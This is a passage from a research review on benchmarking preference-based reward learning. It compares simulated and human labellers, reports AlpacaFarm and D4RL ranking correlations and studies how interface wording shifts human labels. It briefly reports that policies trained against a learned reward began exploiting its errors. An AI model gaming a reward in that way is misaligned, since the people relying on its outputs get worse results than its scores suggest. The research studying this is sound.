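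One way round this is to label a larger pool in advance and let each method choose from it. Shin and colleagues did this in their pilot, but each person had answered only 100 queries. The pool would be more useful if people compared every pair within a fixed group of segments. With 45 segments there are 990 pairs, or about an hour of work at four seconds each. Any selection rule could then choose any pair in the group, and LiRE could also be tested, because each segment would appear in many comparisons. But 45 segments show only a little of what an agent can do, and the pool still wouldn't cover new behaviour that an online agent learns.

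A teacher model fitted to human answers can respond to any query instantly and in the same way for every laboratory. However, the teacher is itself a learned reward, so its answers may be unreliable when an online agent behaves in new ways. It may also unfairly favour methods whose reward model has the same design. Fitting several teachers of different designs, each to answers from a separate group of people, would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the choice of teacher.

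The remaining option is to compare many methods with scripts, then test a few of them in a small live study with people who answer while the agent trains. This is the only one of these options that covers delay, fatigue and new behaviour together. It is also the hardest to repeat, and it needs software that can retrain quickly while somebody waits, which Shin and colleagues' ensemble couldn't do.

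### Ranking methods as people would

A simulated teacher can disagree with people on many pairs and still be good enough for a benchmark, as long as it puts methods in the same order. To test this, researchers run several methods with simulated feedback and again with human feedback, then compare the rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

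where $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite.

Dubois and colleagues ran this test for language models in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. They built 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, and flipped a quarter of these annotators' training labels at random. They used several methods to improve a small model, LLaMA 7B, and measured how often judges preferred its answers to those of a reference model. Simulated annotators gave both the training labels and the final judgements in one version of the test, and crowd workers gave both in the other.

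| Model | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers by learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (trained on such best answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on all the example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (trained on the preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |

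The published correlation of 0.98 includes models such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which any sensible judge could tell apart. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94. Only four of those learned from preferences, while the other two were fine-tuned to imitate examples. Simulated and human annotators ranked these four in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

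Dubois and colleagues skipped the human evaluation of two other methods because those methods had done badly in development. If simulated feedback had wrongly made a good method look bad, this test wouldn't have found it.

AlpacaFarm's most useful result for other benchmarks is that a simulated annotator can agree with people on individual labels about as often as they agree with each other and still be unreliable for comparing methods. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three people roughly two-thirds of the time, about as often as another person did. With human labels, pushing the learned reward higher improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse, because the model began to exploit the reward's errors. With the GPT-4 labels, this decline never appeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which people ranked first.

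The random flips were the main reason the decline returned, and Dubois and colleagues chose a 25% rate because it was the lowest they tried that brought it back. This is a reasonable way to tune a simulator, but reproducing the decline isn't an independent success because they tuned the simulator to produce it. Even after this tuning, the two kinds of feedback weren't interchangeable. The best setting for PPO's penalty on moving away from the starting model was ten times higher with human labels than with simulated ones. A method developed in simulation will therefore probably need to be tuned again with human feedback.

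Dubois and colleagues list other limits. The instructions were simple, every trained model started from LLaMA 7B, and the judgements came from 13 crowd workers, who tended to prefer longer answers. The researchers also dropped one worker whose answers matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker was probably careless, but dropping them moved the human results slightly towards the simulator's.

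The result is also hard to apply to robots. In most language-model training, one answer counts as a single decision, so total reward and regret lead to much the same preferences. In control tasks, the two can differ greatly.

### A rough version for control tasks

Yuan and colleagues' published D4RL scores allow a crude version of the test. They combined three offline algorithms with two reward models and trained each of the six combinations separately on scripted and crowd labels. The table compares how the combinations rank by average score under each type of label. The last column counts how often the same reward model scored higher under both types of label with the same algorithm.

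| Tasks | Rank correlation | Same reward model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.37 | 2 of 3 algorithms |
| AntMaze | 0.89 | 1 of 3 |
| Adroit hand | 0.94 | 2 of 3 |

The two high correlations are less reassuring than they look because they mostly reflect large differences between the algorithms. On the Adroit hand tasks, for example, TD3BC scored below 6 with any labels, while IQL scored about 50, so almost any teacher would rank the two correctly.

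Preference benchmarks are more often used to compare reward models. In nine comparisons between a transformer and a simpler model, scripted and crowd labels agreed on the better model only five times, about as often as expected by chance. The transformer won eight of the comparisons with crowd labels and four with scripted labels. A researcher using scripted labels would have called the two models equal, while one using crowd labels would have recommended the transformer.

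This evidence is weak. Each score averages three seeds, some leads are under one point, and a few published scores look like copying errors. Both rankings also use the task reward as the final score, whereas Dubois and colleagues had people judge the trained models. Still, the evidence doesn't support the idea that scripts rank reward models as people do. Kim and colleagues' transformer also compared better with its rivals when the labels came from people. A proper test would need more runs on datasets where the reward matters.

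### How the question changes the answer

The designer still influences the labels when people replace a script. *Influencing Humans* studies whether an interface can lead people to answer as a chosen preference model predicts.

The participants watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a point or two, with small bonuses for coins. The participants learned these rules before comparing short clips, most of them three moves long, so the researchers knew the task reward behind their answers. Each experiment had a control group and two groups that the researchers tried to influence, usually one towards total reward and one towards regret.

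Displaying each clip's total reward or regret on the screen moved people's answers towards that quantity, although nobody told them to use it. In the *Residual Reward Models* experiment, volunteers saw each segment's total reward above the animation, so their labels were probably closer to those a script would give than they would have been without the number.

Teaching people to calculate total reward or regret also worked. When they moved to a new game with a spaceship, the lessons on total reward still had an effect, but those on regret didn't. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Regret also left less room for improvement, because people without lessons already judged largely by it. Their answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained in total reward fitted the total-reward model.

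The mildest change was to the question's wording. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards total reward. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved them towards regret, but by too little to rule out chance.

Wording can also have an unintended effect. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer "to start with", because they wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up, including any luck involved. The only significant shift was towards judging paths by regret, which means judging the decision and ignoring the luck.

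These experiments are small, with nine people per group in the wording test and ten in the lesson experiment. The significance tests count their 450 or 500 answers as separate observations, so one or two unusual people could matter more than the test results reflect. The filtering in the lesson experiment was also uneven, as the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Either the regret lessons also taught the game better, or the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable.

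Closer agreement with a preference model didn't always produce a better reward function. After people were taught about total reward, their answers fitted the total-reward model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers did comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to total reward being a weak source of information, which earlier work by Knox and colleagues had shown.

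Influencing the labellers can be sensible when building a product, but it is a danger in a benchmark. If a laboratory trains its labellers to add up rewards, they do what a script could do for less money, and methods that assume people judge by total reward will look better than they would with ordinary people. Two laboratories could also collect labels for the same clips and rank methods differently because they asked different questions. A benchmark therefore has to fix the instructions, examples, wording and screen layout, and publish them with the labels. Collecting a second set of answers with a different question would show how much the ranking depends on the question.

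### A concrete specification

Four environments would cover most of the problems the existing benchmarks have exposed.

| Environment | Reason to include it | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze from D4RL | Ordinary people can judge the clips, and a constant reward does badly | Task reward |
| Button press from above, using Choi and colleagues' replay data | Success was 88% with the task reward and 12% with zero reward | Success rate |
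| Two-legged robot standing, with new recordings | People and scripts led to very different agents | Human judgement of videos |
| Left turn in traffic | Crowd labels beat a hand-written reward | Share of cars that reach their destination |

The recordings for the last two would first have to pass the constant-reward test with each offline algorithm the benchmark allows.

In each environment, 50 people would share 2,000 training pairs, with one judgement per pair. The training pairs would consist of 1,010 random pairs and all 990 pairs from a group of 45 segments, so that query rules have pairs to choose from. Fifteen people would judge each of another 200 pairs for testing, and everyone would see ten pairs twice, to separate slips from stable opinions. Each person would make 110 judgements per environment. The total across all environments would be 22,000 judgements, costing about $3,700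 at 17 cents per judgement.

The release should contain every raw vote, including ties and "can't tell", with an anonymous ID for the annotator, the time taken, the order of the queries and the side of the screen each clip appeared on. Votes from people who failed the attention checks should be flagged but kept, so that others can test a different filter. The release should also include scripted answers to the same pairs. Anyone who publishes a new method could then run it on both sets of labels, and each paper would add another entry to the ranking test.

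For the environments with a numerical score, an agent's result $J$ could be rescaled as

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J - J_{\text{zero}}}{J_{\text{task}} - J_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $J_{\text{zero}}$ and $J_{\text{task}}$ are the results of the same algorithm trained on zero rewards and on the task reward. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary reward model succeeded 25% of the time on sweep-into and 50% on dial-turn. The rescaled scores are 0 and 58, because an agent with no reward also succeeded 25% of the time on sweep-into. For the standing robot, judges would compare videos of the agent with videos of one trained on the task reward, and the score would be the share of comparisons it wins, with draws counting half. Each method would need at least ten runs per environment, and results should stay separate by environment, since an average would hide the differences that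 justify having several.

Testing claims about online learning would also require a live round. Running four methods ten times each on both the maze and the standing robot, with 200 answers per run, would take 16,000 answers and cost about $2,700, plus pay for waiting time. A different person should teach each run, so that the spread between runs includes the differences between people. At least one of the four methods should be one that did badly with the scripted teacher, to check whether it also does badly with people.
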